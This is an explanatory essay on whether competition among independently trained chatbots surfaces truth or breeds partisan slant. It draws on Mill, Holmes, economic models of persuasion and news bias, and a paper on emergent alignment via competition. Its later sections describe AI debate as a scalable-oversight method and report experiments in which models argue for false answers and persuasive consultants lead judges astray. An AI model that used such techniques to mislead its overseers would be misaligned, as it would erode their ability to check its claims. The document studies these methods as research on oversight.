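# Can Competition Among Independently Trained AI Models Surface Truth, or Does It Amplify Partisanship?

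## What would it mean for competition between models to surface the truth?

A large language model, or model, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots run on these models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, Anthropic makes Claude, Meta makes Llama and an assistant called Meta AI, and Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok. DeepSeek is one of several Chinese competitors. People ask these chatbots factual questions, including ones that divide political parties, and the answers sometimes differ.

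Some people see that disagreement as useful. If several companies sell rival models, one company's model can correct another's errors, and no single company decides what the public hears. People have long made the same argument for free speech and a free press. Critics reply that rival sources may just as easily tell each side what it likes to hear. Much depends on how the competition works, especially on who picks the winner.

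### What rival models share

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the words of an enormous body of text, most of it from public web pages. As a result, Zhang argues in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, a 2024 law review essay, the more often a claim appears in that text, the more likely the model is to repeat it, whether or not it is true. The next stage is fine-tuning. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. Many chatbots also use grounding, in which the software searches the web when a user asks a question and builds the answer from the results.

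Independently trained models are models from different developers, each of which filters its own data, recruits its own raters and sets its own rules about what the chatbot should refuse. These models may still train on much of the same data. Zhang gives OpenAI's published figures for the training data of GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT. Of about 499 billion tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), 410 billion came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that any competitor can download.

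Grounding can also make rival models depend on the same search engine. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, a 2026 law review essay, Stucke puts Google's share of general search outside China at roughly 90 percent and argues that other developers must rely on Google's results or fall behind on recent events. In September 2025, days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, Stucke asked two chatbots to contrast it with the political assassinations of the 1960s. Gemini returned eight paragraphs. Meta's model returned two sentences, which mentioned the shooting and pointed the user to news outlets, apparently because it had no search engine. So two models can differ because of their search access rather than their judgement, and they can agree because both used the same search results.

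Agreement among models is better evidence that an answer is right when their errors are more independent. Suppose three models each get 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the questions, and a majority vote is right on 89.6 percent. If they all miss the same questions, they are wrong together on 20 percent, and a majority vote is right on 80 percent, the same as one model alone.

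### The marketplace of ideas

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for open argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that silencing an opinion deprives people of the chance to exchange error for truth if the opinion is right, and if it is wrong, of the clearer understanding that comes from truth's "collision with error", which he considered almost as valuable. He thought that, very commonly, the unpopular opinion is mistaken overall but contains some truth that the popular one lacks.

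Mill's argument depends on people's ability to correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, which requires somebody to keep putting the facts and arguments in front of them. He did not believe that truth wins simply because it is true. He counted the idea that it always triumphs over persecution among the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat to each other. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities crushed it each time. He also wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident.

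The comparison to a market came sixty years later, in Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld convictions under the Sedition Act of 1918, a law against many kinds of dissenting speech. The defendants faced twenty years in prison, according to the National Constitution Center. In the dissent's best-known passage, reprinted on the University of Baltimore's teaching page *Abrams v. United States*, Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He called this theory an experiment. Solomon, in *History Speaks*, traces the theory back through Mill to John Milton's *Areopagitica* of 1644.

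In *United States v. Associated Press*, the federal judge Learned Hand (1943) extended the idea from censorship to business. The Associated Press was a news cooperative with more than 1,200 member newspapers, and its by-laws let members block their competitors from joining. Hand's court ruled against the by-laws, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1945. Hand wrote that free speech rests on the belief that people reach sound conclusions more often by hearing "a multitude of tongues" than by letting an authority choose for them. Many people would always think this folly, Hand added, "but we have staked upon it our all". The ruling opened the cooperative's dispatches to more newspapers, which strengthened the members' competitors but also let more of them print the same reports. Similarly, rival chatbots can compete while learning from the same web pages and querying the same search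 engine.

A competition needs someone to pick the winner. In Holmes's sentence, the audience does this by accepting an idea. Zhang explains that the theory gives listeners the final say and assumes that truth will win the largest share of them. The argument therefore depends on a judge who tends to pick what is true, because more competitors only give a bad judge more ways to go wrong. Legal scholars have doubted this premise for decades, and Zhang collects their main reasons: more information is not reliably better information, ideas backed by power do not compete on equal terms with the rest, and people judge claims partly by their politics. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, asks whether digital technology has undermined Mill's factual assumptions.

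Mill conceded that free discussion does not cure sectarianism and often makes it worse, because people reject a truth more violently when it comes from an opponent. He thought the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". If he is right, the same debate can inform bystanders while hardening partisans in their views.

### Four ways to pick a winner

In a **debate**, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks one answer. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, sometimes through cross-examination, in which one questions the other to bring out inconsistencies. The judge doesn't have to know the answer beforehand, but must recognise which case withstands criticism. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an assigned answer. Mill would have expected consultancy to work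 badly, because he thought few mental attributes are rarer than the ability to judge fairly between two sides when only one has an advocate.

A **prediction market** uses money and an actual outcome in place of a judge. Traders buy and sell contracts that might pay $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents is a forecast of roughly 70 percent. A trader who puts the chance at 80 percent expects to gain ten cents on each contract bought at that price, and the buying pushes the price up. Once the result is known, traders who were wrong have lost money to traders who were right, however persuasive either side sounded. This works only for a narrow range of questions, because the market needs an event that will settle the matter, by a date and a rule that traders accept in advance.

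**Annotation** relies on raters who usually disagree. On the social network X, users write Community Notes, which correct other people's posts or add context to them, and other users rate the notes. A bridging algorithm uses these ratings to score the notes, favouring those approved by people who are normally at odds. X labels the notes that pass "helpful" and shows only those to the public. A note that one camp approves and the other rejects stays hidden, however large the first camp is. The algorithm relies on the assumption that people with opposite biases will seldom approve the same claim unless it is sound, and does not check facts.

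In the **chatbot market**, customers choose between models by using or paying for one product rather than another. They often ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they have trouble telling a correct reply from a fluent wrong one. They may also prefer a chatbot because of its price or speed, or because it tends to agree with them. Stucke reports that Meta is tailoring its assistant to each user's interests, culture and way of thinking about the world. This arrangement is the closest to Holmes's marketplace, and the one in which the choice of model depends least on whether its answers are true.

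### Success, and three ways to fail

Competition surfaces the truth if it leads people to more accurate conclusions than the best single source would have given them. Suppose a judge is right 60 percent of the time when working alone and 75 percent of the time after hearing two models debate. The debate improves the judge's accuracy, but it fails this test if one of the models is right 85 percent of the time when asked directly, because the judge would have done better to accept that model's answer. The test is demanding, and in one way unfair, because people may not know beforehand which source is best or whether they can trust it.

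Measuring accuracy also requires a question with a factual answer. Zhang distinguishes two senses of "truth" in the legal literature: statements that match the facts, and opinions that are good to hold. Zhang finds the second closer to the spirit of the marketplace metaphor, but only the first can be tested. An answer about whether violent crime fell last year can be checked against the facts, but an answer about whether a city should hire more police can't be marked right or wrong, because it depends partly on values.

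The arrangements can fail through **agreement on an error**, where all the rivals give the same wrong answer and nothing prompts the audience to doubt it. Mill described the human version, in which people trust "the world", meaning their own party, sect, church or class. He observed that the same causes that make someone a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking.

Another failure is **silence on contested matters**, when a chatbot declines to answer, or the raters never agree and no note appears. Mill thought quietly suppressing half the truth was a worse evil than violent conflict between its parts. Mattox and Krosse, in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*, cite DeepSeek's chatbot, which was asked whether Russia invaded Ukraine and replied that a yes or no might not fit the official narrative. Silence is easy to miss in the statistics,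 because a system that answers only easy questions will have an excellent record on them. That record means little without a count of the disputed questions it didn't answer.

A **polarized equilibrium** is a stable state in which each source serves one camp and neither source nor audience gains by changing. For example, one chatbot might be popular on the left and another on the right, each with a slant, meaning selective or coloured reporting that favours its own side. A company that removed the slant would annoy its customers and win few from the other camp, who already have a product they like. A customer who switched would get answers that seem wrong to them. Neither the companies nor their customers would therefore change, even though the companies compete and customers can choose freely between them. Economists have built formal models of when rival sources reach this state.

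### Scoring a forecast

Markets, and often models, give probabilities rather than plain answers, and a single event cannot prove an 80 percent forecast right or wrong. Many forecasts together can be judged on their calibration and on how informative they are. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance occur. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who says 50 percent for every flip of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the flips.

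The Brier score also takes account of how informative the forecasts are. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given to event i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The coin-flip forecaster scores 0.25 every time. Suppose that incumbents win seven races out of ten. Someone who gave every incumbent 70 percent is calibrated and scores 0.21. Someone who gave 90 percent to the seven winners and 10 percent to the three losers scores 0.01.

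Because the error is squared, a forecaster who announces probability q for an event whose true chance is p has an expected score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q equals p, so overconfidence and excessive caution both worsen the average score. The second term is beyond the forecaster's control and is largest when the event is a toss-up. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same set of questions, since 0.10 on lopsided elections may take less skill than 0.20 on close ones.

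### Hopes and doubts about open competition

Mattox and Krosse, who work at the advocacy group Stand Together and its affiliated trust, expect open competition between models to advance knowledge, and see government control of what models say as the greater danger. They want regular public rankings of models, like a free-speech ranking of American colleges whose top scores rose from 64 percent in 2020 to nearly 80 percent in 2026. The college ranking concerns how freely people may speak rather than whether what they say is accurate.

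Stucke favours competition policy too, but doubts that truth will emerge where companies earn money by holding people's attention, since another competitor may just add to the outrage. The essay cites a study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, which found that false stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. But Twitter relied on advertising, and a company that sells chatbot subscriptions may have different incentives.

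## When does theory predict that rival sources reveal the truth, and when that they split the audience?

Economists have modelled rival sources mathematically for decades and reached sharply different conclusions. In some theories, competition makes self-interested sources reveal everything they know, while in others each source picks one camp in the audience and gives it a slanted account. In both cases economists look for an equilibrium, a state in which no source could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The main difference is in what they assume the audience wants.

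### Advisers who can withhold evidence but not fake it

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can rely on advisers who have a stake in the decision. In their theory, advisers can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

A shrewd enough decision maker can learn the truth without competition. Suppose a seller can prove a product's quality, which runs from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 will prove it. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has a 9 at best, and probably less, so a seller with a 9 also gains by speaking up. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7, and so on down the scale. Only a seller with a 1 has no reason to speak, so buyers correctly infer that a silent seller has a 1.

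Many buyers are less suspicious than this, or don't know what the seller could have proved. Competition can protect them, but Milgrom and Roberts found that having several advisers is not generally enough. The advisers' interests must conflict so that, whenever the buyer is about to reach a wrong conclusion, at least one adviser prefers the right one and can prove it. If one carmaker hides a fault in its brakes, a rival with sound brakes will point it out, but neither company will mention a fault that both cars share.

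### When competition leaves people knowing less

Companies can compete for customers and still have no reason to inform them. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in persuasion*, give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a one-in-five chance of suiting any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to suit them. Each company can stay silent or run a test that shows every patient whether its drug suits them.

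| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 tests | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each cell gives the share of all patients who buy from company 1 and then from company 2. If both companies stay silent, the cautious patients buy nothing and the companies split the rest. If only one company tests, it sells to the fifth of patients whom its drug suits. The other patients learn that the drug doesn't suit them, and the less cautious ones buy from the silent rival. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whether the other stays silent (25 percent against 20) or tests (40 against 34). Both stay silent, although both would sell more if both tested. A merged company would run both tests, because it would then sell to 68 percent of patients instead of 50. In this example, a regulator who blocked the merger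 to protect competition would leave patients less informed.

The trouble arises because each company can test only its own drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competing sources never reveal strictly less than colluding ones, whatever the sources want, if and only if each source could add on its own any information that all of them could supply together. Colluding sources choose whatever gives them the highest total payoff. If competing sources revealed less than colluding ones would, at least one of them would be better off under the colluders' choice. That source could supply the missing information alone and would do so, so revealing less cannot be an equilibrium. Drug companies would meet the condition if each could commission independent trials comparing both drugs.

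A general-purpose chatbot can discuss almost any subject, so chatbots probably fit the condition better than companies confined to their own products. But the theorem compares competition only with collusion, not with full disclosure. If every source wants to keep something from the public, colluding sources will stay silent about it, and competing sources may too. Competing sources may also reveal different facts from the ones colluders would choose, so that neither set is clearly more informative. The theorem also assumes that no source can drown out what another has revealed, which is optimistic for the internet.

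Other work suggests that competition usually leads sources to reveal more, though not always everything. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), the same two economists let sources see their results privately and choose what to report. They found that more competition still tends to bring out more information, as long as the audience can verify the reports. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, Au and Kawai (2020) studied rivals who each describe their own proposal to a customer. Each rival reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they approach full disclosure only as that number approaches infinity. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) had people play the sources and the audience. Two sources revealed more than one did, and the audience earned more as a result, but the sources did not reveal everything.

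### Biases that cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They ask whether a person can get good advice from several models when every developer wants something different from what the user wants. They describe each party's wishes with a utility function, which gives a score to every combination of the user's action and the true state of the world. Their central condition is that some weighted average of the developers' utilities comes close to the user's own:

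| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε, for every action a and state y

Here u is the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the utilities of the k developers, and the weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. The constant c raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The remaining gap, ε, measures how far the market as a whole is from what the user wants. The weights have to exist, but nobody needs to know them.

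The paper's own illustration is a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug makers. Suppose there are two makers, A and B. Each values the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. For a patient who would gain 0.6 from drug A and 0.5 from drug B, the scores are:

| Doctor prescribes | Patient's benefit | Maker A's utility | Maker B's utility | Average of the makers |
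|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Exactly one maker collects the bonus whichever drug the doctor picks, so the average is always the patient's benefit plus 0.15. Once c removes the 0.15, ε is zero. When drug A is better for the patient, maker B would like the doctor to choose wrongly, but maker A gains by making sure the doctor learns that drug A is better. The roles reverse when drug B is better.

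Now suppose that both models favour drug A, perhaps because its maker sponsors both. The average then equals the patient's benefit plus 0.3 for drug A, and the benefit alone for drug B. No constant can remove a bonus that only one drug receives, so even the best choice, c = −0.15, leaves ε at 0.15. If a patient would gain 0.5 from drug A and 0.6 from drug B, both developers score drug A at 0.8 and drug B at 0.6, so neither has any reason to correct the other. Adding ten more models with the same preference would not lower ε or give any developer a reason to correct the others.

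Biases can also cancel only in part. If the doctor could prescribe no drug, the original two makers would both prefer prescribing something to prescribing nothing. The average bonus would be 0.15 for either drug and zero for no drug, which with equal weights leaves an ε of 0.075. The makers' opposing preferences between the drugs would still cancel, but their shared bias towards prescribing would remain. Rival chatbots might likewise correct each other on party politics and still share a bias towards, say, whatever keeps people chatting. Whether the political biases of real models oppose each other is an empirical question.

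Biases can also cancel by chance. If every developer aims at the user's utility and misses in a random direction, the average of many attempts lands close to the target. Collina and colleagues show that the condition then holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of models k satisfies

k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

With ten possible actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 415 models. Fewer might be enough, because the formula allows for the worst case. But only a handful of companies train leading models, and companies that share data and methods are unlikely to make independent errors.

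### What the user is guaranteed

In this theory, each developer first commits to a way of conversing, which in practice means training and releasing a model. The user knows how the released models behave, talks to them, forms a belief and then takes an action that the developers care about. Collina and colleagues prove three results about the equilibria of this game.

The first result covers a user who consults all the models and reasons perfectly. If a single perfectly aligned model (one whose developer wants exactly what the user wants) could teach this user the best action, then consulting the misaligned models leaves the user at most 2ε worse off than consulting the aligned one. The proof resembles Gentzkow and Kamenica's. In equilibrium, no developer would gain by switching to the perfectly aligned model, so the weighted average of the developers' utilities wouldn't rise either. That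 average is within ε of the user's utility both before and after the switch, so the user can't be missing out on more than 2ε.

The second result allows for a less calculating user, who honestly reports current beliefs at each turn and usually picks the option that looks best. The perfect model now has to teach the user only roughly how good each option is. This works when the user's information and the model's are substitutes, meaning each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The guarantee is weaker because it allows for extra losses from short conversations and from the user's occasional poor choices.

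In the third result, the user tests all the models and then signs up with the best one. The loss is again at most 2ε, and Collina and colleagues need no assumption about how much the user could learn from a perfectly aligned model. If the loss were larger, at least one developer would gain by releasing the perfectly aligned model and winning the user. Of the three results, this one is closest to how a company chooses a chatbot supplier.

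All three results hold only if developers take their rivals into account. An example in the paper's appendix shows how much this matters. A judge faces a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3, and scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores only from convictions, getting 2 if the defendant is guilty and 1 if innocent. The defence lawyer scores only from acquittals, getting 2 if the defendant is innocent and 1 if guilty. Their scores add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel.

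Suppose that each lawyer prepares a case as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge without evidence will convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents every innocent defendant as innocent, and half of the guilty ones as well. A judge who hears "innocent" then faces even odds of guilt, and in this example acquits. The judge's average score is 5/3, the same as for convicting everybody without listening, while full information would give 2. A prosecutor who notices what the defence is doing can double their expected payoff, from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing the truth. So a user who collects answers from several models may gain nothing from their opposite biases if each developer built its model without considering the others.

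The theory also relies on the strong assumption that users know how each model behaves and draw the right conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that equilibria of such games are hard to compute, so real developers may never reach one. They also assume that all users have the same utility function, which is plainly untrue of political audiences.

### Does the condition hold in practice?

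Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect models can match a person better than any single model in it. For ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, they told the model GPT-4.1 mini to answer as an ordinary person with common sense, and treated its scores on 1,000 scenarios as the "human" view. They then created 100 imperfect imitators by rewording the instruction. For MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the target was the average rating real people gave each film, and they again used 100 differently worded instructions.

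The best weighted combination of all 100 imitators had about 52 percent less error than the best single imitator on ETHICS, and about 75 percent less on MovieLens. A plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single imitator. The results were similar when the researchers started from six distinct characters for each dataset, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for ETHICS, and fans of different film genres for MovieLens.

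They also used OpinionQA, which combines Americans' answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys with the answers of nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents in each of four surveys, a weighted combination of the models matched the person's answers better than any single model did. The match generally improved as they added models.

These experiments support the idea that a mixture can be closer to a user than its parts, but they are a lenient test of the condition. The hundred imitators were one model given different instructions, so the ETHICS and MovieLens results are weak evidence about independently trained models. The reported error is an average over many questions, whereas the condition limits the largest error over all actions and states. The datasets concern morals, tastes and opinions, so a good match shows agreement with a person, not factual accuracy.

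A separate set of simulations computed equilibria for small markets of up to six developers. The user never did worse than the theory's lower limit and often did much better. In most cases, adding a second developer brought a large improvement.

### Readers who like to hear that they are right

In all of these theories the audience wants to make a good decision. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, consider readers who also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. A newspaper in their theory learns a number d, such as a figure for how the economy is doing, and prints n = d + s, where s is the slant. A reader who believes the number is b, and pays a price P for the paper, gets the utility

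U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

The first term, ū, is what the reader gets from news in general. The second is the reader's dislike of slant, and its strength is χ (chi). The third is the reader's dislike of news that conflicts with the belief b, and its strength is φ (phi). The slant that suits this reader best is

s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

If χ and φ are equal, the ideal newspaper for this reader prints a number halfway between the data and the reader's belief. It can do this without printing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two reports of a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate and quotes a gloomy economist. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", mentions only the small increase and quotes an optimist.

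The effect of competition depends on the readers. If φ is zero, so that readers want only information, neither a monopolist nor competing newspapers slant, and competition only lowers the price. If φ is above zero and all readers share the same belief, a monopolist slants towards it. Two competitors each slant towards it as much as a monopolist would, so again only the price falls. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign affairs as an example, since most of a country's readers may hold similar views of a rival nation.

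### Why two outlets move apart

On political topics, which divide readers, competition changes the news itself. Suppose that χ and φ both equal 1, that beliefs are spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and that readers value news enough to buy a paper in any case. A monopolist who wants to sell to everyone slants towards the average belief, 0. With two competitors, one slants towards −1.5 and the other towards 1.5, both more extreme than any reader's belief.

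If the true figure is 0.4, the monopolist prints 0.2, while the left-hand outlet prints −0.55 and the right-hand one 0.95. The average squared gap between what people read and the true figure rises from 0.04 with the monopolist to about 0.60 with the two rivals.

The outlets move apart so they can charge more. Readers will switch between similar outlets for a small discount, which keeps prices down, but they need a larger discount to switch between very different ones. The following table, calculated from Mullainathan and Shleifer's formulas, shows what happens if the right-hand outlet stays at 1.5, the left-hand outlet tries different positions, and both then adjust their prices.

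| Left outlet slants towards | Its price | Rival's price | Its share of readers | Its revenue (price × share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.21 | 3.79 | 45.8% | 1.47 |
| −1.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50.0% | 1.50 |
| −1 | 2.71 | 2.29 | 54.2% | 1.47 |
| 0 | 1.88 | 1.13 | 62.5% | 1.17 |

If the left-hand outlet moved to the centre, its share of readers would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent. But its rival would respond by cutting its price from 3 to 1.13, the left-hand outlet would have to cut its own price too, and its revenue would fall by 22 percent. It therefore stays at −1.5, and the right-hand outlet stays at 1.5 for the same reason. Readers also stay where they are, because the other outlet costs the same and annoys them more. The equilibrium is polarized even though nobody in the theory has a political motive and both outlets know the true figure.

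The extreme positions depend on price competition. If both papers were free and wanted as many readers as possible, each would gain readers by moving towards the middle. Many chatbots are free or cost about the same as their rivals, so this part of the argument may not apply well to them. Even without price competition, readers' taste for agreement still leads to slant. A single company that owned two newspapers would also give each camp its own version, though it would have no reason to take positions more extreme than those of its most extreme readers.

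### What a reader of both outlets learns

Mullainathan and Shleifer also consider a conscientious reader, who reads both newspapers. They assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out. Suppose there are ten facts about the economy, six good and four bad. The right-hand newspaper prints all six good facts and one bad one, while the left-hand newspaper prints all four bad facts and two good ones. Someone who reads only one gets a distorted picture, but someone who reads both sees all ten facts and knows as much as the editors do. In the numerical case above, the two newspapers slant in opposite directions whenever the true figure lies between −1.5 and 1.5.

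If both newspapers slant the same way, the second adds little, because a reader of both learns only what the less slanted one prints. A conscientious reader is so better off in a country where readers' prejudices differ than in one where everyone shares the same prejudice. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. With the drug makers' models, too, the truth came out when the biases were opposite and stayed hidden when they were shared.

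Reading both outlets works perfectly only if each fact that one omits appears in the other, and less well if some facts appear in neither. It also requires that nobody invents facts, but a person who combines the answers of two chatbots may combine their fabrications as well. The theory also assumes that the conscientious reader, who resembles Mill's disinterested bystander, is too rare to influence what the outlets print.

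### When people want the truth but cannot check it

Slant can arise even when readers want only accuracy. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005), readers are unsure which outlets are reliable and judge them partly by whether their reports sound plausible. This gives outlets a reason to say what readers already believe.

In a simplified example, a reader is 80 percent sure that crime fell last year and thinks a news outlet is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to be guessing by coin flip. The reader therefore expects a reliable outlet to report a fall with probability 0.8 and a guessing one to do so with probability 0.5. If the reader assumes the outlet is reporting honestly, a report of a fall raises the estimated chance that it is reliable from 50 percent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62 percent, while a report of a rise lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29 percent.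 An outlet that knows crime rose therefore has an incentive not to say so, because the report would damage its reputation with this reader.

The calculation changes if the reader may later learn the truth. An outlet that correctly reported the rise would go up to 67 percent in the reader's estimation, and one that reported a fall would drop to zero. With these numbers, honest reporting earns a better reputation on average if the chance of exposure is above about one in three. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias where people receive independent evidence about what happened. They also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, and they present empirical evidence consistent with both predictions. A rival can help expose a false report, which an outlet with the same owner has less reason to do.

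This theory suggests that competition between chatbots should work better on next week's election result than on whether an old policy caused a recession, because most users will learn who won the election but may never learn whether the policy caused the recession.

### Competition supplies what users want

The newspaper theory predicts both outcomes, depending on φ, the strength of readers' taste for news that confirms their beliefs. When φ is zero, outlets report the data as they are. When φ is above zero and the public is divided, their reports diverge. The difference comes from readers' tastes, since the newspapers' motives are the same in both cases.

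The hopeful results about AI depend on the same condition. Collina and colleagues show that, in their theory, users get nearly as much of what they want as a perfectly aligned model would give them. The theory assumes that users care about the results of their actions and not about how pleasant the advice is, so the best model for them is one that tells them what they need to know. But for a reader with φ equal to χ, a source designed purely to please would move every report halfway towards what the reader already thinks. A market could give that reader exactly what they want and still leave them misinformed. In these theories, competition leads to truth only for users who want it, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that even those users may need a way to find out afterwards who was right.

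People probably want accuracy more on some questions than on others. If a doctor prefers agreeable advice to accurate advice, patients will soon get sicker. But voters can prefer agreeable news about crime or the economy with almost no consequences for themselves if it's wrong, because one vote rarely decides an election.

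## Does hearing two models argue help a judge who cannot check the facts?

The judge in a debate experiment only has to pick the correct answer, so a taste for agreeable news, which leads newspapers to adopt opposing slants in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, should matter less. The task is hard because the judge knows less than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

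Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They left that claim for experiments to settle, since it might hold for some judges and subjects but not others.

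### A debate about a holiday

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

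The judge hears nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, but this does no harm if both debaters are strong, because a debater with a better objection would have used it. The judge can treat silence as a sign that no better objection exists, much as the buyers in Milgrom and Roberts's theory treat a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. Debaters also cannot change their answers. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, Bob wins, because Bali has already beaten Alaska.

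The same method can settle claims far too large for the judge to check. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The rules make her divide that total between the two halves of the range, so at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob picks out a wrong count, Alice divides it in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with ideal debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

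"AI Safety via Debate" tested this with images of handwritten digits. One program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing inked pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that never saw the rest of the picture. When shown six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. In debates over six pixels, the honest program beat all nine possible false answers on 88.9 percent of images. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent, but only to 59.7 percent if the lying program didn't have to name its false digit in advance.

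Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The programs could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. A debater needs to be able to show the judge the relevant evidence, even against an opponent who is plainly lying.

### Stories the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between language models using questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, so a debater could quote selectively but could not pass off an invented line as real.

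| What the judge had | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 93% | about 89% |

The human figure in the last row comes from the makers of the question set. People who judged debates were nearly as accurate as people who read the story. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges by the same 28 points, but they were still much more accurate when they had the story. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody can give the judge the evidence, or when the judge can't tell whether an expert is being honest.

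Human judges were also more accurate when they were confident. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgments made with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 percent of them. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. When judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations.

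### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive consultants hurt

Khan and colleagues found that the judge chose the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were. They made their models more persuasive mainly by having them write up to sixteen versions of each argument and using the one that another model picked as most convincing. They ranked 20 debaters in a tournament, using the Elo system that rates chess players.

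In consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Suppose judges believe one consultant 85 percent of the time when it argues for the right answer and 40 percent of the time when it argues for the wrong one. They are then correct 85 percent of the time when the consultant is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong, or 72.5 percent overall. If judges believe a more persuasive consultant 95 and 70 percent of the time, their accuracy drops to 62.5 percent. If they always believed the consultant, they would be correct 50 percent of the time.

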